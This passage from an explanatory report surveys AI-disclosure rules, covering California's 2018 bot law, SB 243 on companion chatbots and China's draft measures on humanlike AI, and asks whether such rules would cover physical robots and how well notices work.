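California has two narrower laws. The older one was passed in 2018 and took effect on 1 July 2019 (UnGovr). It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An owner who discloses the bot avoids liability (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). The law defines a bot as an "automated online account" (LegiList, *AB 410*), so it doesn't apply to a robot that talks to people in a shop. After generative AI spread, lawmakers proposed updating the law, but the bill stalled in committee in August 2025 and has not become law (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025).

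The newer law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, in *SB 243*, summarise the law's definition of these as AI systems that give humanlike responses in ordinary language and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind the child at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

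SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. (EPIC, a privacy group, gives the date as 1 July 2027, but according to Digital Policy Alert that is when annual reporting starts.) The law doesn't mention robots, but a talking robot that kept someone company would seem to fit its definition. A simple voice-controlled speaker is exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law and, on the same day, vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. According to DLA Piper (2025), he thought the stricter bill might amount to a total ban on children using them.

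SB 243 came after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and one of the mothers campaigned for it. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' view that concrete harms move people more than distant ones. It also shows that lawmakers can act on machines that seem human without being prompted by images of robots.

China's internet regulator published draft measures on 27 December 2025 for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI and not a person, remind them if they showed signs of depending on it too much, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft refers to products as well as services, and to interaction through text, pictures, sound, video and similar means, so it could cover a robot companion, but probably not a robot that only carries boxes.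 Comments closed on 25 January 2026, and a final text with different terms may have replaced the draft since then.

| Rule | What people must learn | Physical robots | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | That they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | Yes, including humanoids and robotic pets | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| California's 2018 bot law | That an online account is a bot, if it would otherwise deceive them over a sale or a vote | No | In force since 1 July 2019 |
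| California's SB 243 | That a companion chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could be misled | Not mentioned, but a robot companion could qualify | In force since 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| China's draft measures on humanlike AI | That they are dealing with AI, with reminders for heavy users | Not mentioned, but a robot companion could qualify | Draft of December 2025; a final text may have replaced it |

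All these rules put the burden on companies, which is reasonable because people are poor at spotting machines. But a criminal who clones a finance director's voice won't disclose it. Against fraud, disclosure rules help mainly by giving the authorities something to prosecute and by making honest systems easier to recognise. They could backfire if people came to assume that anything without a notice must be human.

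A notice may also fail to change how people feel about a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that people may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they know it is a computer. A lonely person who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year has probably always known that it is software.
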